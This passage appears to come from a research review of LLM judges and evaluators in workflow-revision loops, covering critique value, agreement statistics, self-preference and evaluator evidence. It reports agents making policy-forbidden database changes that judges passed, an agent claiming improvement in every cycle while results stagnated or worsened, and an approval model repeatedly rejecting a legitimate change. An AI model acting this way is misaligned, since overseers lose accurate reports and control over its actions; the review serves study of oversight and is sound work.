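A refined workflow in Mimosa or Inherit-MAS has an advantage over the first version because the system has made more attempts, the evaluator has chosen among them, and the generator has read a critique. Only the benefit from the critique depends on what the evaluator wrote.

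Making more attempts and choosing reasonably well among them can produce a large gain without any critiques. Suppose each new workflow has a one-in-three chance of solving a certain task. Three independent workflows will include at least one success 70% of the time. If the evaluator picks a successful one in two-thirds of those cases, the success rate rises from 33% to 47%. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the actual gain would usually be smaller. But Mimosa's improvement with DeepSeek, from 32.4% to 43.1%, is also smaller, so extra attempts and selection could account for it.

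Several experiments could isolate the critique's contribution. The generator could receive only the score, or the score with a blank critique. It could receive a critique of a different run, which would be just as detailed but contain the wrong information. Or the generator could write the same number of workflows independently, with the same evaluator choosing the best. Neither Mimosa nor Inherit-MAS includes any of these controls. Mimosa cost $1.70 per task with DeepSeek, and Legrand and colleagues could have spent that on running four independent workflows and having the evaluator choose among them.

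In the Inherit-MAS results, the last version of the workflow was not clearly better than the first, which gives some reason to doubt that the critiques do much. They may still help by giving the generator something new to try. Every model call in the main tests used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so asking for five workflows with the same prompt could have produced nearly the same one five times. Testing the generator with critiques of other runs, which would also prompt new ideas, would show whether the advice itself matters or whether any prompt to change something works as well.

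Self-Refine, a simpler method from 2023 in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, also had discouraging results. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds of revision, it averaged 71.1 on the five benchmarks in *HierFlow*, below the 72.2 for a single plain call. Taking the most common of five independent answers averaged 73.7 and beat Self-Refine on every benchmark. This is close to a fair comparison of critiques with extra attempts, since three rounds of feedback and revision also take several calls. But Self-Refine revises answers rather than workflows, and the model has no trace or tool results to use when it criticizes itself.

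Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gains from revising workflows don't come only from extra attempts. They gave several methods the same token budget on BBEH-Mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the agents. A single agent leveled off near 29%, even with a million tokens per task. A majority vote among independent agents peaked at around 360,000 tokens and then got worse. The system that revised its workflows reached 44.5%.

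This advantage need not come from the feedback, however, because the system also started from workflows that people had designed. In a separate test, the team varied the starting workflows and the number of revision steps:

| Starting point | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent only | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Three human-designed workflows | 45.2% | 49.1% | 47.6% |

Starting the search from human-designed workflows added about 15 points, while additional steps added no more than four. With that starting point, going from three steps to five made the results slightly worse.

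The system also did much worse when another team tested it. In Hu and colleagues' own WorkBench test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it completed 44.5% of tasks, and a single agent completed 40.1%. When Wei and colleagues adapted it to run on GPT-4o-mini, it completed 30.8%, and their single agent completed 41.5%. The second test doesn't refute the first, because it used a weaker worker model, different tasks and a competitor's adaptation, but it suggests that the benefits of revision depend heavily on the setup.

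*HierFlow* came closer to isolating the effect of feedback by testing a version of its system that could not revise its initial division into subtasks. Accuracy on MATH fell from 53.7% to 50.6%, which suggests that feedback from the runs improved the division. But the restricted version also cost about a third less per question, so less computation may have contributed to the drop. A version that searched without dividing the problem cost 80% more than the full system but reached only 51.2%, so extra spending alone was not enough to match the full system's accuracy.

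A company could test this more directly on its own workflow. It would give the generator the real critiques for half of a set of marked contracts and critiques of different contracts for the other half, keeping the evaluator and number of rounds the same. If F1 against the lawyer's lists rose equally in both halves, the company could drop the critiques and spend the money on more attempts.

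## How often evaluators are right

An evaluator's scores and critiques are useful to a generator only if they are usually right, which can be measured in several ways. One is repeatability, or whether the evaluator gives the same verdict when it reads the same trace twice. Others are whether its verdicts agree with those of people who read the trace, whether they agree with those of a benchmark scorer, and whether it ranks workflows in the correct order, which a search for a better workflow depends on. An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

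An evaluator can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. For example, an evaluator that treats automatic-renewal clauses as harmless will pass a report that missed one, no matter how many times it reads the report.

An evaluator can be right about most runs and still rank workflows in the wrong order. Suppose workflow A succeeds on 80 of 100 contracts and fails on the rest by losing pages, which the evaluator never detects. Workflow B succeeds on 85 and fails on the rest by raising false alarms, which the evaluator always detects. The evaluator passes all 100 of A's runs and 85 of B's, so it ranks A first even though B is better and 180 of its 200 judgments (90%) are correct. An evaluator that overrates every workflow by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

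### Agreement beyond chance

High agreement is easy to reach when most runs succeed. If a lawyer passes 90 of 100 runs, an evaluator that passes everything agrees with the lawyer 90% of the time without catching a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall pass rates but judged independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the evaluator that passes everything, $p_e$ is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. A second evaluator might catch 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly fail 8 good runs. It also agrees with the lawyer 90% of the time, but its $p_e$ is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772, so its kappa is 0.56.

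*MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use images and tools, has several judges, one of which checks whether the simulated user in each run behaved properly. This judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs. The annotator had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90. The actual judge caught 4 of the 10 failures and raised 17 false alarms, for a kappa of 0.14.

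Raw agreement is usually much higher than agreement corrected for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on three general benchmarks and found a difference of 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some models moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that leads a published table may be a poor choice for contracts. Models with highly repeatable judgments also often had a strong bias toward answers in a particular position.

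### Forbidden changes that a judge approved

In one run on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an airline agent canceled a reservation at a customer's request, even though the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely. A judge model passed the run, but the benchmark's scorer failed it because the database no longer matched the expected state.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 runs on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one twice. Im gave the judge the conversation and the tool calls, but not the policy or the expected result. The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs, but agreed with the benchmark scorer on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the scorer failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the scorer passed. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.07.

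Two people labeled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge had passed all 11, and adding the full policy to its prompt didn't change that. In the main experiment, the software had shortened 57 of the 120 transcripts. When given complete transcripts, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 without the full policy and all 11 with it.

Im then tried stronger judges, all with complete transcripts. The table compares them with the benchmark scorer and with a simple rule that checks, without calling a model, whether the task required a database change and whether one took place.

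| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
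| Benchmark scorer | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, was clearly better than the older models, though it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct. A generator that acted on those verdicts would often repair workflows that already worked. All of these judges come from one company and used much the same prompt, so another model or a better prompt might balance these two kinds of error better.

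The rule's perfect record is limited evidence of its accuracy, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule detects. Someone must also specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the rule doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one. People found 53 runs in which the agent's decision to change or not change the data was wrong. The rule caught 24 of them, and most of those it missed were expected changes with the wrong content or timing. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy, and the benchmark scorer caught 40. Still, the rule costs nothing to run, and a company could easily add it alongside a judge.

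### Why the benchmark scorer is not the only standard

When a judge and a scorer disagree, the human labels help show which is wrong. The annotators, Im and a colleague at the same company, worked without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone.

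Their labels on the first question, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, show that the benchmark scorer wrongly passed 7.0% of runs and wrongly failed 11.2%. The original judge wrongly passed 39.9% and wrongly failed 1.8%. The judge was much too generous, but when it disagreed with the scorer, the scorer was sometimes wrong. *AgentRewardBench* had found in 2025 that rule-based scorers for web agents also undercounted successes.

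A scorer that compares only the final state can also miss broken rules. For example, an agent might skip a required identity check and then make a change that turns out to be allowed. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of data-changing calls on the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was correct. On the policy question, none of the evaluators did better than answering "compliant" every time, which would have matched the human labels on 68.8% of runs.

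People also found that question hard. The two annotators agreed on whether the agent had handled the request in 84% of runs, but they agreed about the policy in only 65%. After they met to clarify the criterion and relabeled the runs, agreement on policy rose to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31 because both had passed more runs, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can therefore be low when one verdict dominates, and it is best read alongside the underlying counts. The annotators settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, so the policy labels are a weaker standard than the task success labels.

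### Tool calls with and without a reference answer

Reference solutions helped GPT-4 grade mathematics in 2023, but they do not help every judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on plans for 3,808 synthetic office tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Five models wrote plans for every task, and each plan was a list of tool calls that were never executed. A program scored each plan against a reference plan on tool choice, argument names, call order and coverage of the request. The judges scored the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference plan and once without it. A judge's accuracy was 100% minus the average gap between its scores and the program's.

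QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 89.1% accuracy with the reference and 85.6% without it. But the reference lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of Gemini's loss came from scoring the order of the calls. In one case, Gemini gave a plan full marks for order even though the plan had only two calls and the reference had three.

As a control, the team gave Gemini reference plans that belonged to other tasks. On hard tasks with plans written by Llama-3.3-70B, its accuracy was 78.9% with either the right or a wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. Having a reference seems to have changed how Gemini scored, whatever the reference contained. A company that gives its evaluator the lawyer's list should check that verdicts get worse when the evaluator gets another contract's list instead.

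On hard tasks without a reference, most of the judges' accuracies fell between 77% and 82%. Verma and colleagues regard this as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the tasks. Much of it has a simpler explanation, because the prompt told judges to give full marks unless they saw a clear fault. A judge that always gave full marks would be exactly as accurate as the plans were good, so its accuracy can be read from the program's average scores:

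| Model that wrote the plans | Always full marks | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |

On plans by Llama-3.3-70B, the best judge without a reference was 0.1 points more accurate than giving every plan full marks, so an accuracy of 84% on these plans is almost no evidence that a judge can find faults. Accuracy fell on harder tasks partly because the plans were worse, which lowers the accuracy of any judge that leans toward full marks. Changing the default mark to 0.5 raised accuracy by no more than 1 point on plans by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, but by 4.1 points on those by Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 points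 on those by SmolLM3-3B.

The program's scores are open to dispute. Human annotators reviewed 120 hard cases, one person per case, and accepted 92.7% of its scores. They were more lenient than the program about extra arguments that the tool would accept. Correcting the disputed scores changed the ranking of the judges, with GPT-OSS-120B overtaking QwQ-32B, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.26. In another case, a plan made two independent calls in the opposite order from the reference. The program scored the order 0.33 and the judge scored it 1. The judge's score is arguably better because either order works.

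### Grading the critiques

An evaluator can pass and fail the right runs and still give bad reasons. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), judge models read customer-service and data-analysis runs one step at a time, flagged any step with an error, and explained the error. Three professional data scientists graded the 1,131 resulting critiques and found 555 fully correct. Another 289 flagged a faulty step but explained the fault badly, and 287 flagged a step with nothing wrong.

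| Judge | Critiques | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

According to the paper, its strongest judge is about 88% accurate at finding the right step and 65% accurate at explaining the error. In the table's pooled counts, the two better judges score slightly lower than that, and GPT-OSS-120B with low effort scores far lower.

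The two kinds of error affect a generator differently. A false flag may lead it to rewrite a prompt that was fine. A poor reason leads it to make the wrong repair to the right agent, which is harder to notice because the agent really did fail. In the contract run, an evaluator might correctly blame the reader but wrongly report that it had misnumbered the clauses. The generator would then fix the numbering, and the appendix would still be missing.

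More reasoning helped a great deal here, but in the tests by Verma and colleagues, turning off QwQ-32B's reasoning changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The tasks differ enough to account for this, since explaining why an agent's step was a mistake takes more thought than comparing argument names with a list.

The annotators graded only the errors that judges had flagged, so the study measures precision. It cannot show how many errors every judge missed, but it can compare how many each one found. On the data-analysis runs, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort produced 33 fully correct critiques and Qwen3-235B produced 19, so Qwen found fewer errors despite its slightly better overall precision. The judges saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, so an evaluator that reads a finished trace might do better.

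In a small follow-up, Pisupati and colleagues let a judge ask an agent to retry doubtful steps. Showing the judge twenty critiques that people had marked as correct improved the agent's success rate slightly. Examples that included bad critiques had no significant effect.

### Telling the better run from the worse

When an evaluator has to choose between versions of a workflow, ranking them correctly matters more than giving each one the right score. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tests this with pairs of customer-service runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task, but the agent has hidden instructions to do better in one than in the other on friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. Two small models compared the runs, and the pair was discarded if either model preferred the run meant to be worse. This left 1,000 pairs.

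Each of 25 models then scored every run separately from 0 to 1. A model got a pair right only if it gave the better run a strictly higher score, so a tie counted as an error. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% to 85.1%, but the low scores came mostly from ties:

| Model | Better run scored higher | Tie | Worse run scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
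| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 6.3% |

Qwen3-4B, the least accurate model, reversed the order of fewer pairs than any other model in the table. It gave high scores to nearly everything, so it often scored both runs in a pair the same. A tie leaves a search at its current workflow, while a reversal moves it to a worse one, and counting both as the same error hides that difference from developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same scores in all three rounds of testing but was still wrong or undecided on a fifth of the pairs.

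Larger models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, reached 79.4%, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over all 25 models, accuracy was 79.5% for friendliness, 67.9% for resolving the problem and 62.0% for clarity. Accuracy was about 73% when one of the two runs was meant to be bad, but 63.4% when one was acceptable and the other good. That is discouraging for late rounds of revision, when most versions of a workflow are at least acceptable and differ little.

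The top scores are hard to interpret because the labels are imperfect. In a sample of the pairs that passed both filters, the majority of three annotators agreed with the intended label 84.6% of the time, which is about the same as Claude Opus 5's accuracy. On the unfiltered sample, pairs of annotators agreed with each other only about two-thirds of the time. In 271 of the 329 pairs about resolving the problem, the benchmark's scorer gave both runs the same result. Some of the answers counted as model errors are probably reasonable disagreements with the labels. The test also compares single runs, and averaging over many runs would make it easier to rank two workflows.

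### Which faults evaluators catch

The most encouraging results come from judges that check specific criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents follow written skill specifications, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with people. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone according to the user's preferences, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria and a kappa of 0.89. These judges used newer models and answered more specific questions than the first judge Im tested, so we can't tell from these figures which helped more.

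*trajectory-judge* inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk, then compared verdicts on each faulty run and its clean original. A small judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that did not. The 45% is little evidence that the judge detected those faults, because it flagged the clean originals only about 5 percentage points less often.

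The study then showed the judge every step. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the difference rose to 69 points when the prompt asked only about the reply, and to 100 points when it told the judge to check each step. This is consistent with *AgentEval*, which found gains from judging steps separately. Natural faults are harder to find than inserted ones, so 100 points is a best case, but a developer can change the prompt without paying for a stronger model.

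Evaluators find it harder to detect faults that no single step reveals. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people about whether an agent had read certain files, damaged its environment or exhausted its resources, but struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant combining its actions across a long log. Similarly, in the tests by Verma and colleagues, the judges were about 10 points more accurate on plans with independent parallel calls than on plans in which later calls combined earlier results. In the contract workflow, an evaluator should find it easier to notice the parser's error message than to work out that a clause flagged by the checker never reached the report.

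Judges also give credit for activity that produced nothing. Among the 143 unsupported scores that Liu and colleagues set to zero, the most common kind went to agents stuck in a loop. Others went to agents that wrote text resembling a tool call without making the call.

Shortening a long trace to fit the evaluator's input can create errors. Im also tested a model that had to approve each database change before it took effect, and that received only the most recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one retail run, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of the tool result, so it had been cut off.

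## Models that evaluate their own work

In Mimosa, Claude Opus 4.5 both designed the workflows and judged them, and Inherit-MAS used GPT-5.4-mini for both jobs. Using one model is convenient but creates two risks. The evaluator may show *self-preference*, scoring output from itself or its model family higher than the quality warrants. It may also miss the same kinds of faults that the generator misses.

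### What the generator and evaluator can share

Suppose the contract workflow has just produced its report of eight clauses, and the company wants to know whether anything is missing. The simplest option is to ask the writer agent in the same conversation. That conversation still contains everything the agent wrote while working, perhaps including a statement that the report covers the whole contract, and the agent's verdict will tend to agree with that text. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had agents handle customer complaints and found that making them criticize and revise their own replies consistently lowered the replies' quality scores. Often the first reply was reasonable and the revision made it worse.

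The company could instead send the trace to the same model in a fresh conversation. This removes the earlier commitments, as long as the prompt doesn't include the writer's defense of its report, but the model's preferences and blind spots remain. If it treats automatic renewal as harmless when it checks clauses, it will probably do the same when it evaluates the report.

A more capable model from the same family, such as a large Claude model evaluating a small one, may catch more mistakes. But a developer is likely to train its models on overlapping data and toward the same idea of a good answer, so they probably share some preferences and blind spots.

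An evaluator from another developer has the least in common with the model it evaluates, but developers train on much of the same public text, and both models may work from the same prompt and trace. If the trace omits a parser error, changing the evaluator won't reveal it.

Mimosa and Inherit-MAS don't quite fit any of these cases. In each system, the evaluator judged the results of a workflow that the same model had designed, but other models ran the worker agents. Most research on self-preference concerns models judging their own answers, so it applies to these systems only indirectly.

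### When a model is right to favor its own work

A strong model should often prefer its own output, because its output is often better. Suppose a model and a rival each write reports on 100 contracts, and a lawyer prefers the model's report on 70 of them. The model then judges the same pairs and picks its own report 76 times. Measured against the lawyer's choices, the model picked its own report only 6 times too often.

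That excess can hide larger errors. Say the model picked its own report on 64 of the 70 contracts where it was better, and on 12 of the 30 where it was worse. The 12 undeserved wins are partly offset by 6 deserved ones that it gave away:

$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{0.30 \times \tfrac{12}{30}}_{\text{undeserved wins}} - \underbrace{0.70 \times \tfrac{6}{70}}_{\text{wins given away}} = 0.12 - 0.06 = 0.06$$

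Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even the 12 undeserved wins may have nothing to do with who wrote the reports. The model may have written a worse report because it misunderstood the contract, and the same misunderstanding would often lead it to choose the wrong report as judge, whoever wrote it. To control for this, they repeat the test on the same 30 contracts but replace the model's losing report with a losing report by another model. If the judge picks the substitute 10 times, authorship can account for only 2 of the 12 undeserved wins.

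The team applied this control to reruns of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 had picked its own worse news summaries a little under half the time, but it picked other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often, so if anything it was biased against itself.

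Some effects were much larger than the average. On multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer a 65% chance of being the better one, 23 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B showed a similar excess of 20 points on math problems, but that figure is based on only 20 problems. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, which matters because developers usually want a large model as the evaluator. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the bias in some models and increased it in others. All of these models are now old, and they chose between two answers, whereas the evaluators in Mimosa and Inherit-MAS score one run at a time.

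### Comparing two judges and two generators

Without a lawyer's verdicts, researchers can look for self-preference by having two models score each other's work as well as their own. Suppose models A and B each write a set of contract reports, and both score every report from 1 to 7.

| | A's reports | B's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Judge B | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Judge A minus judge B | 1.2 | 0.6 |

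Judge A gives higher scores to everything, so its 5.8 for its own reports proves little. Both judges also rate A's reports higher, which suggests that those reports really are better. The difference of differences removes both effects:

$$(5.8 - 4.6) - (5.0 - 4.4) = 1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$$

Judge A scores A's reports 1.2 points higher than judge B does, but scores B's reports only 0.6 points higher. The 0.6-point difference between those gaps is consistent with self-preference, but it doesn't identify which judge is responsible. Judge A rates A's reports 0.8 points above B's, while judge B rates them 0.2 points above. If the lawyer also rated A's reports 0.8 points above B's, all of the bias would be judge B's, and if the lawyer rated them 0.2 points above, it would all be judge A's.

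*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) applied this method to about 3,700 conversations with 25 customer-service agents built on models from six developers. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 favored agents built on Claude by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. An older pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave nearly the same result, 0.67.

The paper attributes the 0.75 to Opus inflating the scores of Claude agents. But the team also had a benchmark scorer's record of which tasks each agent completed, and this can take the lawyer's place. Averaging the published ranks, where 1 is the best of the 25, gives a different picture:

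| Agents | By task success | By Claude Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three GPT agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Opus ranked the Claude agents about two places below their rank by task success, and GPT-5.5 ranked them five places below it. GPT-5.5 put all six Claude agents below two Qwen agents that had completed fewer tasks than any of them. Much of the 0.75 may therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents. Both judges ranked the three GPT agents highest, so Opus did not favor its own family. The judges also scored service quality and policy compliance, so their rankings needn't match task success exactly.

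A difference of differences cancels out a judge's general leniency, but not a tendency to use more of the scale. The Claude agents completed 78% of their tasks on average and the others about 51%. If Opus spread its scores more widely than GPT-5.5, it would therefore give the Claude agents a bigger lead than GPT-5.5 did, regardless of who built them.

### Why the findings differ

Ng and colleagues avoided that problem by standardizing each judge's scores. They had four models judge replies to customer complaints and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three. Every judge favored its own replies, by 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's figure equals roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

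The paper describes this as a preference for each judge's own family, but the judge and the favored agent were always the same model. The only other related models tested were two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 scored GPT-4o about the same as the other judges did and scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower, so GPT-5, at least, showed no sign of favoring related models.

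These measurements also lack an outside standard. For any one agent, the four judges' deviations must add up to zero, so one judge being too generous to itself can produce the same deviations as the other three being too harsh. DeepSeek and Qwen both scored Llama's replies relatively low, which would make Llama look biased even if its scores were right. Three people had rated 200 of the conversations, but the team used their ratings to choose a main judge rather than to check which judges were biased.

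The effect also varies between models. Calculated from the published figures as a difference of differences, it is about 0.38 standard deviations for Llama and Qwen but only 0.03 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the two models that handled complaints best.

Verma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 both write and judge plans for office tasks. They used the program that scored the plans as an outside standard, and measured how far GPT-5.4's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were above or below the program's.

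| Criterion | GPT-5.4's own plans | Four other models' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | −0.026 | −0.080 to +0.040 |
| Argument names | −0.019 | +0.052 to +0.096 |
| Call order | +0.172 | −0.066 to +0.008 |
| Coverage of the request | −0.077 | −0.018 to +0.009 |
| Average | +0.012 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

The average shows almost no self-preference because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. By the program's standard, GPT-5.4 scored the order of its own calls far too generously. It was harsher on its own argument names and coverage than on other models'. A general preference for its own work would not produce this pattern.

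The program's strictness could plausibly explain the +0.172. It takes off points when independent calls are in a different order from the reference, and if GPT-5.4 often writes such plans, any sensible judge would score them higher than the program does. Verma and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as a control judge, and on average it treated GPT-5.4's plans much like other models' plans. But the paper reports no control figure for call order, and GPT-OSS-120B is also an OpenAI model. The scores they already have from the Claude and Gemini judges on the same plans would be a better test.

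The customer-service test by Chang and colleagues is poorly suited to detecting self-preference, because the same model produced both runs in each pair. An evaluator that added 0.1 to every score for its own model family's output would usually still rank the two runs correctly. This bias would cause an error only if it pushed both scores to the top of the scale and created a tie. Some of the evaluators had also helped to generate or filter the pairs, which could raise their accuracy for reasons unrelated to self-preference.

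These studies disagree largely because they compared the judges with different things. Bodhwani et al. and Ng et al. compared judges with each other and report the clearest self-preference. Verma et al. compared them with a program and found almost none on average, while Roytburg et al. found that little remained on average after their control. The type of task probably matters too. The quality of a reply to an angry customer is partly a matter of taste, and models can differ in taste without either being wrong. Roytburg et al.'s control removed about 99% of the measured bias on math problems but only 68% on a test of truthfulness. Much of the bias remained on multiple-choice questions, however, even though they have definite answers.

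### When self-preference changes a decision

Self-preference barely affected the rankings in either study of customer service. Opus's rankings correlated with task success at 0.94, and GPT-5.5's at 0.84. In the complaints study, all four judges ranked GPT-5 first, DeepSeek second, Qwen third and GPT-4o fourth, so the DeepSeek judge ranked a competitor above itself.

In a revision loop, the effect on rankings should be smaller still, because one generator usually writes every version of the workflow and a constant bonus leaves their order unchanged. But the bonus matters when the score has to pass a threshold, such as Mimosa's 0.9. An extra 0.05 would turn a 0.86 into a 0.91 and end the search too early. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds with a judge from a different developer. The bonus also matters when the company compares the generator's workflow with one that an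 engineer or another model designed.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous in a loop because they affect some versions more than others. An evaluator that doesn't recognize automatic renewal as a problem will prefer a version that misses an automatic renewal clause to one that raises a false alarm, even if it has no bias toward its own output.

### What the evaluator can see

A separate evaluator still needs evidence that the agent did not write. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent and its tools the same and changed only what the evaluator could see. The agent made a series of changes, and simulated users it had no access to determined whether each one was a real improvement.

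In one arrangement, the agent judged its own changes. In a second, a strong judge model read the full text of the agent's work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the evaluator could consult the simulated users.

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. When the loop used the agent's own verdicts to choose which changes to keep, it kept all of them and ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. The strong judge was more selective, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

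The same judge accepted no false improvements on a task where success was visible in the work itself. This supports the paper's argument that the judge's earlier errors came from missing evidence rather than poor judgment. The details of the feedback mattered less than the decision to accept or reject. The average result was 110.0 when the external evaluator returned only that decision, without the measurements behind it, and 113.0 when it gave full feedback.

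Park and Choi conclude that a better judge is not enough when success depends on something outside the agent's text. One pilot with a single agent can't establish that as a general rule. The external evaluator also had an ideal source, because it consulted the same simulated users that defined success. A real company would have to use slower and noisier evidence, such as how many of the flagged clauses its lawyer later disputes. Their practical lesson still applies to the contract workflow, where giving the evaluator direct access to the last six pages would probably help more than replacing it with another developer's model that reads only the report.

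Bodhwani and colleagues found something similar when they asked judges from two developers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to rate conversations as the customer would, without seeing the task or the agent's tool calls. The agent had failed in 57.3% of the 150 sampled conversations and in 59.5% of those that each judge rated as satisfying, so neither judge's approval was useful evidence of success. People rating their satisfaction did no better, as the agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying.

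The failure rate was 40.2% across all conversations, 32.7% among those Opus approved in the customer's role, and 20.0% among those it approved when it could see the task and the tool calls. The instructions also changed between these two tests, from rating how the conversation felt to rating whether it solved the problem and followed policy, so the added evidence may not fully explain the drop from 32.7% to 20.0%.

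### Errors that different models share

Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. When Bodhwani and colleagues compared agents whose success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, Opus ranked the less successful agent higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). Averaging the scores of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also misranked 27 pairs. Ranking only the pairs whose scores were far enough apart lowered the error rate to 14.8% but left more than half of the 87 pairs unranked.

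The paper's explanation, that the judges get the same pairs wrong, is only partly convincing. In another of its analyses, which compared five sets of scores, 60 close pairs were ranked wrongly by at least one set, but only 4 by all five. One set came from a judge in the customer's role, so the analysis doesn't compare evaluators alone. The errors evidently overlap enough to make averaging useless here, but they are far from identical.

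Verma and colleagues also found no benefit from averaging. On hard tasks without a reference plan, six judges from four developers had a combined accuracy of 79.5%, while the best single judge reached 79.8%. At least some of this shared error came from the prompt, which told judges to give full marks by default. Pairs of judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time without the reference plan, but only 79.1% of the time with it. High agreement among evaluators can therefore mean they are all following the same poor instruction.

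Starting a fresh conversation keeps the agent's earlier claims about its work out of the evaluator's context, and using another developer's model removes the most direct source of self-preference. Neither change supplies missing evidence or corrects a misleading prompt, and two models can still overlook the same risk in a contract. Before choosing an evaluator, a company can collect the problem clauses that its workflow missed and the lawyer found. It can then give each candidate the contracts and the workflow's reports, without the lawyer's list, and count how many of the missed clauses the candidate finds. That count matters more than whether the model comes from the generator's own family.

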